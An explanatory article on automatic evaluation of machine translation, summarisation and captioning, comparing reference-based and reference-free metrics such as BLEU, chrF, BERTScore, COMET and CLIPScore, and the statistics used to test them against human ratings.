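# Reference-based and reference-free evaluation of generated text and images, and when each is reliable

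## What a reference is and what each kind of score looks at

Computer programs translate documents, summarise reports, answer questions, caption photographs and draw pictures from written descriptions. Having people judge the results is the most convincing way to evaluate them, but it costs a lot, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that take an output and return a number. Some metrics compare the output with an example of a good one, usually made by a person. Others use only the output and the input that the system was given.

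*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives an example from German-to-English translation. The *source* is the input to the system, here "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater". The *candidate* is the output under test, here "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat". The *reference* is an output that evaluators accept as good for that source, here a human translation, "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover". *Kater* can mean "cat" or "hangover", and the candidate wrongly translates it as "cat".

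In image captioning, the source is a picture. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) quotes two captions that people wrote for the same image in MS COCO, a large public collection of captioned photographs: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". Suppose the first is the reference and a captioning program produced the second. The candidate is a good caption, yet it shares no words with the reference. COCO has at least five human captions for each image, so a candidate normally has several references, and a metric may pool them or use only the one closest to the candidate.

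Other tasks have the same parts. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists the inputs and outputs of eight text tasks, including the first five here, and image generation can be described in the same way.

| Task | Source | Candidate | Typical reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Text in the original language | Translation | A human translation |
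| Summarisation | One or more documents | Summary | A summary by a person |
| Question answering | The question and any background material | Answer | An accepted answer |
| Dialogue | The conversation so far | Next reply | A reply that a person gave |
| Image captioning | Image | Caption | Captions by people |
| Image generation | Written prompt | Image | A picture that fits the prompt |

Researchers often write "hypothesis" for the candidate and "gold standard" for the reference. Ito and colleagues write "context" where most people write "source" or "input", because a few dialogue metrics use material that the system never had, such as what the speakers said next.

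### Two functions

A *reference-free score* is a function of two things:

M(source, candidate)

A *reference-based score* has a third:

M(source, candidate, reference)

Both return a number. In machine translation, reference-free scoring goes by the name of quality estimation, or QE.

Deutsch and colleagues, who set out both functions, note that reference-based metrics do not always use the source, although the second formula includes it. BLEU, the classic translation metric, counts short runs of words that the candidate shares with the reference and does not use the German sentence. SPICE, a caption metric, looks for objects, attributes and relations that the candidate shares with the references, and Anderson and colleagues say that it disregards the image. For these and many other metrics, the function is really M(candidate, reference). Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free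 MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, call this arrangement source-free, a term that is easy to confuse with reference-free but means nearly the opposite.

A *hybrid metric*, such as COMET, a prominent one for translation, takes the source, candidate and reference together. But a metric can take the source as input and still produce a score that barely depends on it. Gain and colleagues therefore distinguish access to the source from grounding in it. The difference shows when the source supports the candidate but the reference contradicts it, because a grounded metric's score should follow the source. An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade outputs, can fit any of these patterns, depending on what its prompt contains.

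### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Counting shared words misses the similarity between "diced veggies" and "chopped vegetables", and it cannot compare a text with a source photograph. Many metrics instead compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, longer texts or images so that similar items lie close together.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build the simplest kind of word vector by counting how often "computer" and "pie" appear near a word in Wikipedia. The counts for "computer" and "pie" are 2 and 442 near "cherry", 0 and 60 near "strawberry", and 1,670 and 5 near "digital". Each pair of counts can be drawn on a graph as an arrow from the origin. The arrows for the two fruits lie close to the "pie" axis, while the arrow for "digital" lies close to the "computer" axis.

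*Cosine similarity* is the usual measure of how well two such arrows agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

For "cherry" and "strawberry", the top line is 2 × 0 + 442 × 60 = 26,520. The arrows are about 442 and 60 long, so the cosine rounds to 1.00. For "cherry" and "digital", the top line is 2 × 1,670 + 442 × 5 = 5,550, the lengths are about 442 and 1,670, and the cosine is about 0.01. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths removes their effect, so the two fruits match almost perfectly even though the "pie" count for "cherry" is more than seven times the count for "strawberry".

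Current models learn their numbers in training instead of counting neighbours, and their lists have hundreds of entries, but the cosine is calculated in the same way. A reference-based metric can take the cosine between the candidate and the reference, while a reference-free metric can take it between the candidate and the source if one model places both in the same space. CLIPScore, for instance, uses a model that turns an image and a caption into 512 numbers each, so the two can be compared directly.

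### What each kind of score takes for granted

Reference-free scoring depends on how well the scoring model interprets the source. To give the "powerful cat" translation a low score, the model has to infer from "nicht krank" (not ill) that this *Kater* is a hangover. If it makes the same mistake as the translation system, the mistranslation gets a high score and nothing else in the calculation can correct it. Metrics that compare embeddings carry a similar risk because they work only if the model reliably puts a source and its good outputs close together. Ito and colleagues warn that not all embedding models do.

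Deutsch and colleagues turn this dependence into a general argument. One can describe a translation system as a function that scores every possible output for a given source, plus a search for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric is also a function that scores every possible output for a given source. Running the search with the metric's scores would therefore give a translation system, and the metric would by definition rate no system higher. They conclude that evaluating systems this way amounts to using one generation model to grade others. The argument does not apply to reference-based scores, because they need a text that the system did not have when it produced its output.

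The argument is sound, but it establishes only that every reference-free metric has an output it scores highest for a given source, not that this output is good. If the scoring model handles the source much better than the systems under test, agreement with its top-scoring output may be just what an evaluator wants. If it is weaker than they are, systems will rank lower for being right where it is wrong. Finding the top-scoring output may also be computationally infeasible, as Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge.

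Reference-based scoring relies less on the scoring model's own judgment and more on the quality of the reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) names two assumptions behind it in translation: the reference is correct, and it is better than the systems being scored. If the human translator had wrongly written "cat", a candidate that correctly used "hangover" would lose marks. The second assumption matters because systems that are worse than the reference usually get closer to it as they improve, but once a candidate is better than the reference, each further improvement may take it further away.

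Reference-based scores also assume that closeness to the reference tracks quality, which is the assumption that holds least well as a general rule. Ito and colleagues call similarity a proxy for quality, but it can be low for a good output and high for a bad one. The pot and pan captions differ widely in wording but mean nearly the same thing. Anderson and colleagues also give "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field", which share five consecutive words but describe quite different scenes. Embeddings reduce the problem by matching meaning more than wording, but the reference is still only one of many good answers.

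Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to find out how many correct translations a sentence has. They built a tool with which annotators write down equivalents for each phrase and then combine them. For "primer ministro" in the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", they list five English versions, including "PM", "premier" and "head of government". The country can come before the title or after it ("of Italy"), the first name can be kept or dropped, and the name and title can be arranged in three ways. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 versions of a six-word phrase. For whole sentences the count runs into billions. Dreyer and Marcu concluded that metrics such as BLEU measure distance correctly but fail because they have too few references to measure it from. If an evaluator had every correct translation, the metric could measure the distance to the nearest one, and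 a perfect translation would always score zero. Nobody has that set for ordinary test material. An evaluator with one reference has to hope that the effects of the missing references even out over many sentences, or that the metric doesn't penalize harmless differences too heavily.

A single reference can also settle something the source leaves open. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's. The target language's grammar may force a translator to choose, or the translator may simply prefer one reading. If the reference makes the proposal Mohan's, a candidate that keeps the ambiguity differs from the reference but is still faithful to the source.

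### Faithfulness and fluency

Quality has at least two sides, which call for different evidence. For translation, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as grammatical correctness and naturalness, and adequacy as how well the translation conveys the meaning of the source. Adequacy is what translation researchers call faithfulness. "He has only one powerful cat" is passable English but gets the meaning of the German wrong, while "He not ill, only have big hangover" would convey the meaning in ungrammatical English.

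A reader can judge fluency from the candidate alone. Shayegh and colleagues gave their fluency-only metric neither the source nor a reference. Judging faithfulness also requires the source, because a fluent candidate may leave out a clause, change a name or reverse who did what to whom, and a reader who sees only the candidate can't detect the error. A reference offers indirect evidence of faithfulness, since it expresses one accepted reading of the source, but a candidate can agree with a reference when both are wrong.

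Some metrics measure only one aspect of quality. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE does not measure fluency and in effect assumes that captions are well formed. A scrambled caption with the right objects and relations could therefore score well. Faithfulness also has limits as a standard. A story should contain things that its prompt does not, and checking the story against the prompt cannot show whether the new material is good.

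*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the distinction between faithfulness and fluency to early translation evaluation campaigns, after which the field largely combined the two into one total of weighted errors. This total is convenient but loses information. If system A is more faithful than system B but less fluent, a single score can put only one of them ahead, so the metric's designer has decided, knowingly or not, which quality counts for more.

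### Why people want to drop references, and why they keep them

The usual complaint about references is their cost. People have to write and check each one, and because good outputs vary so much, one per source is often too few. Qualified translators may be hard to find for a new subject area or a language with little written material. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks, because there is no sensible way to collect all the good replies to a remark in conversation or all the good stories from one premise.

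No reference is available in live use. A translation service has only the source and its own output when it warns a customer about a doubtful sentence or picks the best of several drafts. Training data also has to be cleaned without references, because writing a new human translation to check every pair of source and translation would defeat the purpose of filtering automatically. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) describes a filter that scores each pair and keeps it only if the score reaches a threshold, which varies with the language direction.

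Some researchers object to references on principle. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, point out that people judge a caption by looking at the image and reading the text, without consulting another caption. Gain and colleagues argue that translation researchers wrongly treat reference-free scoring as a fallback when it should come first, because the source defines a faithful translation and the reference is only an aid.

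People still use references for good reasons. A model can compare two English sentences more easily than it can compare English with German, or text with an image. Kim and colleagues note that a reference may also carry clues from the context that nobody could recover from a single source sentence. A translator who had the whole document would know whether the rejected proposal was Ravi's or Mohan's, so the choice made in the reference would be evidence of the correct meaning. Reference-free evaluation can also require a lot of human work. Many reference-free metrics are learned metrics, models that researchers train on large numbers of human ratings to predict quality. Where nobody has collected such ratings, writing references for a test set may take less work.

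## How to test a score against human judgment

Researchers also use human ratings to decide whether to trust a metric, a process known as meta-evaluation. Several systems produce outputs for the same sources, people and the metric both score the outputs, and a statistic measures how well the two sets of scores agree. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has run the best-known series of these tests since 2007.

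WMT reports a metric's agreement with human judgment at two levels. At segment level, researchers check whether the metric scores better translations above worse ones, usually for a single sentence or paragraph. At system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the averages put the systems in the right order.

### How people score translations

WMT has changed its rating method several times. At first, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024, *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*). Later they rated each translation separately from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. Crowdworkers supplied many of those ratings. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag consider them less reliable than the expert ratings that replaced them.

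The expert protocol is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and record the error's type and whether it is minor or major. The score is calculated from these errors, not chosen by the annotators. A translation normally loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so two minor errors and one major error give −7, and a translation without errors gets 0.

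In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters also mark errors as minor or major, but they skip the error categories and set the final score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. Two raters can therefore mark the same errors and give different scores. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports guidance that describes 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

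Raters in these protocols score each translation on its own, which makes it hard to score small differences consistently. Kocmi (2026) said in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, an announcement to participants, that the organisers were preparing a contrastive protocol for that year, in which people evaluate several translations of one source together.

### Agreement on five outputs

Suppose people and a metric both score five outputs for the same source:

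| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| Metric | 80 | 85 | 50 | 15 | 20 |

People rank the outputs A, B, C, D, E, and the metric ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five outputs make ten pairs. The metric agrees with people on eight of them and reverses A–B and D–E, so its *pairwise accuracy* is 80%. *Kendall's tau* subtracts the disagreements from the agreements before dividing by the number of pairs:

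τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% in one paper and a tau of 0.6 in another can be the same result. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50% and a tau of about 0.

*Pearson correlation* accounts for the size of the differences between scores. It is the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores after subtracting each list's average. The averages here are 60 and 50, which leaves (35, 30, 0, −30, −35) for people and (30, 35, 0, −35, −30) for the metric. The correlation is 4,200 / 4,250, or 0.99. The two reversals hardly lower it because each involves a gap of only 5 points. Spearman correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, gives 0.8. The same scores can yield 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99 depending on the statistic, so readers can't interpret an agreement figure unless the paper names the statistic it used.

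Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag added one point at (100, 100) to an invented set of noisy scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but a tau of 0.82.

None of these figures shows that a developer who used the metric to choose the best of the five outputs would get B instead of A. The eight pairs that the metric ranked correctly are all at least 30 points apart on the human scale, while the two it reversed are 5 points apart. Without D and E, only three pairs remain, and accuracy falls to 67% and tau to 0.33. With only A and B, accuracy is zero and tau is −1. Both measures fall because the easy comparisons have been removed, even though the metric's scores are unchanged.

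Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found this drop in real data in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* They took English-to-German translations from WMT 2023 and calculated Spearman correlations between metric and human scores among translations of the same source. The hybrid metric COMET had a correlation of 0.461 across the full range of quality but only 0.202 among translations with no major error. The correlation for GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge built on GPT-4, fell less, from 0.462 to 0.368. They matched the sample sizes, so a smaller sample does not explain the drop. Correlations fall partly because the human scores of good translations are within a few points of one another and often tie.

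In the datasets that Agrawal and colleagues examined, between 19% and 63% of translations had no marked errors. A metric that did well on a mixture of strong and weak outputs may therefore be little help in choosing between two strong ones.

### Ties between outputs

Error counts produce many equal scores. In the WMT 2022 data for English to German, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source had tied human scores. Most versions of Kendall's tau give a metric no credit for scoring these pairs as ties.

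Deutsch, Foster and Freitag give an example of six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four tied translations. The version of tau that WMT used for several years gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed counting a pair as correct if the metric gets the order right or correctly predicts a tie. By this measure, the first metric scores 0.93 and the second 0.60.

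Their measure puts metrics with many decimal places at a disadvantage, because these metrics almost never give two outputs the same score. In the 2022 data, a version of COMET tied 1.3% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge tied about 70%. *Tie calibration* compensates by treating any two metric scores within a threshold, ε, as equal. It tries every useful value of ε and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. If people had scored A equal to B and D equal to E in the five-output example, a threshold of 5 would have turned both reversals into correct ties and raised the accuracy to 100%.

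Perrella and colleagues object that the procedure tunes ε on the same human scores it then uses to test the metric, and that metrics with finer scales gain more from the tuning. To show this, they added tiny random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which made the metric no better at judging translations. In a simulated test with no human ties, the altered version would rank second and the original second to last. Setting ε on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because the share of ties varies between datasets. For Chinese to English, it was 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

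An uninformative metric can also score high on accuracy with ties. On the 2022 English-to-German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, while the best real metric scored 60.5%. Judging either score against a baseline of 0% or 50% would be misleading.

Another weakness is that accuracy treats a one-point disagreement like a twenty-point one. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) instead. PDP takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for each pair of translations of the same source, then calculates one Pearson correlation over the differences from all sources. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, WMT adopted PDP as its segment-level statistic in 2026.

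PDP suits an evaluator who cares mostly about serious errors, but is less suitable for choosing among nearly perfect drafts. With a single source, it equals the ordinary Pearson correlation, so the metric in the five-output example would score 0.99 despite ranking the wrong output first. Like Pearson, PDP is also sensitive to a single extreme score.

### From single outputs to whole systems

A developer choosing between two translation systems needs to know which is better on average. From 2021 to 2023, WMT tested how well metrics identify the better system by using pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which people and the metric favour the same system. Every pair counted fully, even if the human ratings could not reliably separate the two systems. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) introduced *soft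 pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which WMT has used in place of pairwise accuracy since 2024.

SPA asks how confident one can be that system i is better than system j. The calculation first takes the difference between their average scores. It then randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual sources and works out the difference again, 1,000 times over. The p-value is the fraction of these shuffles in which i's advantage is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that j is, and 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. Each pair of systems gets one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, and SPA averages the agreement between them:

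SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Suppose the human p-value is 0.01. A metric with the same p-value gets full credit for that pair. One with 0.5 gets 0.51, even if its average score very slightly favors the system humans prefer, and one with 0.99 gets 0.02. An overconfident metric loses just as much credit. If the human p-value is 0.5 and the metric's is 0.01, the credit is again 0.51.

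SPA also separates metrics more finely. The 14 systems in one WMT test form 91 pairs, so ordinary accuracy can take only 92 values. Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics shared 11 accuracy values on that test, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Lavie and colleagues found that the two statistics gave very similar scores on the 2025 results, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

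The best metric for comparing systems may not be the best for judging single outputs, because averaging reduces random error but leaves consistent bias in place. Suppose one system is 2 points better than another on every source, and each metric score has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The metric would pick the better system only about 53% of the time on a single source, but more than 99% of the time when averaged over 1,600 sources. If the metric also added 3 points to everything the weaker system produced, perhaps because that system's style scores higher, the weaker system would lead by 1 point on average, and adding sources would make the metric more likely to pick it.

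In the 2025 WMT results, which of two metrics agreed better with human judgment depended on the level of comparison. GPT-4.1, judging translations without references, beat chrF, which counts short runs of characters shared with a reference, by 0.849 to 0.789 at system level. At segment level, chrF won by 0.554 to 0.489. The two levels use different statistics, so scores can only be compared within a level. Evaluators should use segment-level results when choosing a metric to filter data or pick the best draft, and system-level results when choosing one to rank systems.

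A system-level correlation needs many systems as well as many outputs, because each system contributes only one point. A common test for caption metrics uses only 12 systems, all from the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Hessel and colleagues point out that two of them submitted identical captions for the images in question, so there may really be 11.

With 12 systems, the correlation between random scores and human judgment varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the best of ten random metrics would reach about 0.45 on average. A researcher who tried ten versions of a metric and published the best could report a respectable correlation that came entirely from chance. Hessel and colleagues, who reported results on this test themselves, concluded that it had "likely outlived its utility" for fine comparisons between metrics.

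### What the raters saw

Raters can judge only what they are shown. Pascal-50S, a widely used test for caption metrics, has 4,000 pairs of captions and 48 human judgments on each pair. Hessel and colleagues note that its raters saw a reference caption and the two candidates, but never the image.

A photograph might show a man walking his dog past a bakery, with the reference caption "A man walks his dog down the street". The candidate caption "A bakery with a striped awning" may be accurate, but a rater who can't see the photograph can't tell. A reference-based metric has the same limitation. A metric that uses the image may be right to give the caption a high score, yet be counted as wrong because its score disagrees with the rater's.

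The results are consistent with such an advantage but do not prove it. When both captions were correct and written by people, CIDEr, a reference-based caption metric, agreed with the majority of raters 65.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reference-free CLIPScore. Pascal-50S also comes with a separate set of 11 judgments per pair. On that set, CLIPScore did better than CIDEr for the same pairs, with 60.3% against 53.7%.

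Flickr8K-Expert, another caption test, is closer to what most users care about, because its raters graded from 1 to 4 how well a caption described the image. MQM annotators likewise mark errors by comparing the translation with its source. Before relying on a reported correlation, it is worth checking that the raters had the evidence needed to judge the quality in question.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

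Raters disagree with one another, so even an excellent metric will not match any one of them perfectly. To find a realistic target, an evaluator can have a second person rate the same outputs and test that person's scores as if they came from a metric.

Lavie and colleagues compared metrics with a second human rater on finding catastrophic translations, those with an ESA score below 10. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that were found with the share of flagged translations that were in fact catastrophic. For English to Egyptian Arabic, where some systems had produced the wrong variety of Arabic, the second rater reached 98% and the best metrics 84%, so the metrics clearly had room to improve. For English to Russian, the second rater reached only 13% and the best metrics 16%. The two raters barely agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic,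 so a metric's low score there is little evidence of its quality.

A second rater can also help test the statistics themselves. DiIanni and Deutsch entered two further rounds of human annotation into the WMT 2023 ranking for English to German. These rounds ranked fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second under PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch count this in favour of PDP because they assume that people judge translations better than metrics do. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a metric trained on many people's ratings might predict a typical rater better than any one person could. A second rater is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit.

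Averaging several ratings reduces the noise and raises the apparent agreement. On Flickr8K-Expert, which has three ratings for each caption, Hessel and colleagues found that SPICE's tau rose from 0.449 to 0.529 when they averaged each caption's ratings instead of treating every rating as a separate data point. Correlations from two papers are comparable only if both handled the ratings in the same way.

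### Sentinel metrics

A metric's scores can match human ratings for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output. To detect this, Perrella and colleagues built *sentinel metrics*, which are trained on human ratings but lack information needed to judge the output properly. One sentinel receives only the source, another only the reference and a third only the candidate. If a sentinel ranks high, the test allows metrics to do well without properly measuring quality, and other metrics may be doing so too.

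The source-only sentinel scores a translation from the source sentence alone, so every translation of a sentence gets the same score. It still ranked fourth on the WMT 2023 Chinese-to-English test, above COMET, when the researchers calculated one correlation over all translations together. It had learned to recognise sentences that are difficult to translate. Long sentences or sentences full of names tend to get worse translations, so predicting difficulty is enough to correlate with human scores.

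Comparing only translations of the same source removes this shortcut, because they all share the same difficulty. Under this comparison, the source-only sentinel dropped to the bottom. The candidate-only sentinel fell only from third to eleventh, because it can still detect real differences in fluency. Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping by source to remove the shortcut, and WMT's segment-level tests now do so.

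The same idea works outside translation. Hessel and colleagues included caption length as a baseline on Pascal-50S, which is a sentinel that doesn't use the image, the references or the words. On pairs with one human caption and one machine caption, length alone agreed with the majority of raters 63.6% of the time. If a metric scores 65% on those pairs, that is almost no evidence that the metric works, even though guessing would be expected to score only 50%.

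Reference-based metrics can benefit from a different shortcut. In Composite, another caption test, some of the captions people rated came from the reference set. If the researcher leaves such a caption among the references, the metric compares it with an exact copy. SPICE's tau on Composite was 0.53 when Hessel and colleagues left the copies in and 0.40 when they removed them.

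## Scoring text against a reference

Suppose the source is the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the reference is "We don't speak Italian." One candidate is "I don't speak Spanish!", a mistranslation that Lavie and colleagues use to illustrate the 2025 WMT task. Another is "Italian is not a language we know," which is correct but worded differently. Several of the best-known metrics wrongly score the first candidate higher.

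### BLEU

BLEU first splits the candidate and the reference into tokens. With everything in lower case and punctuation separated, the reference "We don't speak Italian." has five tokens: "we", "don't", "speak", "italian" and the full stop. BLEU then counts *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive tokens, and calculates a precision for each n, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

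The mistranslation shares two of its five tokens ("don't" and "speak") with the reference, or 40%, and one of its four word pairs, or 25%. The correct candidate shares three of its eight tokens ("italian", "we" and the full stop), or 37.5%, and none of its seven word pairs. The mistranslation therefore scores higher on both measures.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain two safeguards against misleadingly high precision. The first is clipping, which credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference where it appears most often. If that reference contains "Italian" once, clipping lowers the precision of "Italian" repeated five times from 5/5 to 1/5. The second is the brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score of candidates that are too short. The fragment "We don't" has perfect precision for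 words and word pairs, but it has two tokens and the reference has five, so the penalty multiplies its score by e^(1 − 5/2), or 0.22. Overlong candidates need no separate penalty because their extra words already lower the precision.

The full formula combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is that of the reference. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Neither candidate shares three consecutive words with the reference, so both would get zero. BLEU normally avoids this by adding up matches over a whole test set before dividing, so a system's BLEU score is not the average of its sentence scores. For single sentences, programs use smoothing. A common version counts half a match for the first n with no matches,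 a quarter for the next, and so on. On a scale of 0 to 100, this gives the mistranslation 21 and the correct candidate 7.

Papineni and colleagues reported that BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-only readers and 0.96 with those of bilingual readers. But the test compared only three systems and two human translators. With five data points, a metric could get a high correlation largely by distinguishing human translations from the machine translations of 2002.

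### chrF and ROUGE

chrF applies the same idea to runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. It gives partial credit when "speaks" appears instead of "speak", which matters most in languages where words have many endings. It also uses recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. After averaging precision (P) and recall (R) over the six lengths, chrF combines them:

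chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. The mistranslation has a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.47, compared with 0.24 and 0.34 for the correct candidate. The mistranslation scores higher again because "don't speak" is a longer shared run than "Italian".

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, so a summary scores higher when it covers more of what the reference covers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It can combine precision and recall, but Lin's evaluations used recall alone.

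Lin shows the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. A version of ROUGE-L that weights precision and recall equally gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. This ranks them correctly, but the second still gets half the maximum score even though it reverses who killed whom.

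The overlap scores for the Italian example, on a scale of 0 to 100, are as follows:

| Metric | "I don't speak Spanish!" (wrong) | "Italian is not a language we know." (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, smoothed | 21 | 7 |
| chrF | 47 | 31 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 40 | 60 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 25 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 40 | 40 |

Only ROUGE-1 ranks the correct candidate first, and it does so because of the full stop. Without punctuation, each candidate matches two of the reference's four words.

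### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model gives every token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. For each token in the reference, the program finds the candidate token with the highest cosine similarity, and the average of these values is the recall (R). The precision (P) is the same average computed by matching each candidate token to its most similar reference token. The final score is usually F1, which is 2PR / (P + R).

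*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu et al., 2023) gives an example from Chinese-to-English translation. The reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved", and the candidate is "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana". BLEU gives the candidate 0.014 out of 1, while BERTScore gives it 0.923. Raw BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so 0.923 is less impressive than it looks, but BERTScore does account for the closeness in meaning between "favorite" and "most loved".

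BERTScore may still get the Italian example wrong. "Spanish" and "Italian" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Suppose the best matches for the reference's five tokens have cosines of 0.80, 0.95, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 in the mistranslation. In the correct candidate, where "don't" has to match "not" and "speak" has to match "know", suppose they are 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. With these invented cosines, recall would be 0.86 for the mistranslation and 0.82 for the correct candidate. BERTScore can make this mistake because it measures how similar the words are, and a serious error may involve a very similar word.

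### Metrics trained on human ratings

BERTScore has no mechanism for penalizing the wrong language more than a harmless change of wording. A learned metric can pick up that distinction from human ratings. COMET-22, the version that Lavie and colleagues used as a baseline, starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in about 100 languages. It turns the source, candidate and reference into one embedding each. A small network then compares the candidate's embedding with the other two and produces a single score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between this score and the rating that people gave the translation. The ratings are mostly direct assessments from WMT between 2017 and 2019.

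Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a larger metric from Google in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. MetricX-25 is built on the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, which they modified to output a number instead of text. Its input contains the source, the candidate, the reference if there is one, the language names and the type of score to predict (MQM or ESA).

Training has two stages. The first uses direct assessments, which are plentiful, and the second mixes these with an equal share of the scarcer MQM ratings. Both stages also include artificial examples of bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary WMT data contains too few for the model to learn from.

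COMET and MetricX have two advantages on the Italian example. They can use the word "italiano" in the source, and they were trained on ratings in which people penalised mistranslations. Neither advantage guarantees a correct score. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic evaluators still gave credit to fluent but irrelevant text in specially designed test sets. A learned score is also harder to check than BLEU, which anyone can recompute by hand.

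Juraska and colleagues also tested how much the reference contributes. They trained one version of MetricX-25 on examples with and without references, then ran it both ways on WMT 2024 data. Leaving out the reference lowered segment-level accuracy by 1.1 points for Japanese to Chinese and 0.6 points for English to German, and raised it slightly for English to Spanish. The wording of the reference matters far more for overlap metrics than for MetricX-25.

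### More references and paraphrased references

BLEU's designers intended it to use several references. It credits any n-gram that appears in at least one reference, and it takes r from the reference closest in length to the candidate. An extra reference helps only if its wording overlaps with that of the candidates. Suppose a second translator had written "Italian isn't a language we know." The correct candidate would then match six of its eight tokens, and its smoothed BLEU would rise from 7 to 54, while the mistranslation would stay at 21. If the second translation were "None of us speaks Italian.", both scores would stay the same as with the single reference.

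Lin found that the benefit of extra references also depends on the size of the test. In a 2003 evaluation of 100-word summaries of several documents, with about 30 summaries per system, using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgment from 0.69 to 0.79. For ten-word summaries, with 624 per system, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.76. Lin attributed the small change to the large sample.

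A larger sample of references does not remove a bias they all share. Human translations often keep traces of the source language in their word order and vocabulary, a style known as *translationese*. A system that translates phrase by phrase will match such references more often than one that writes naturally.

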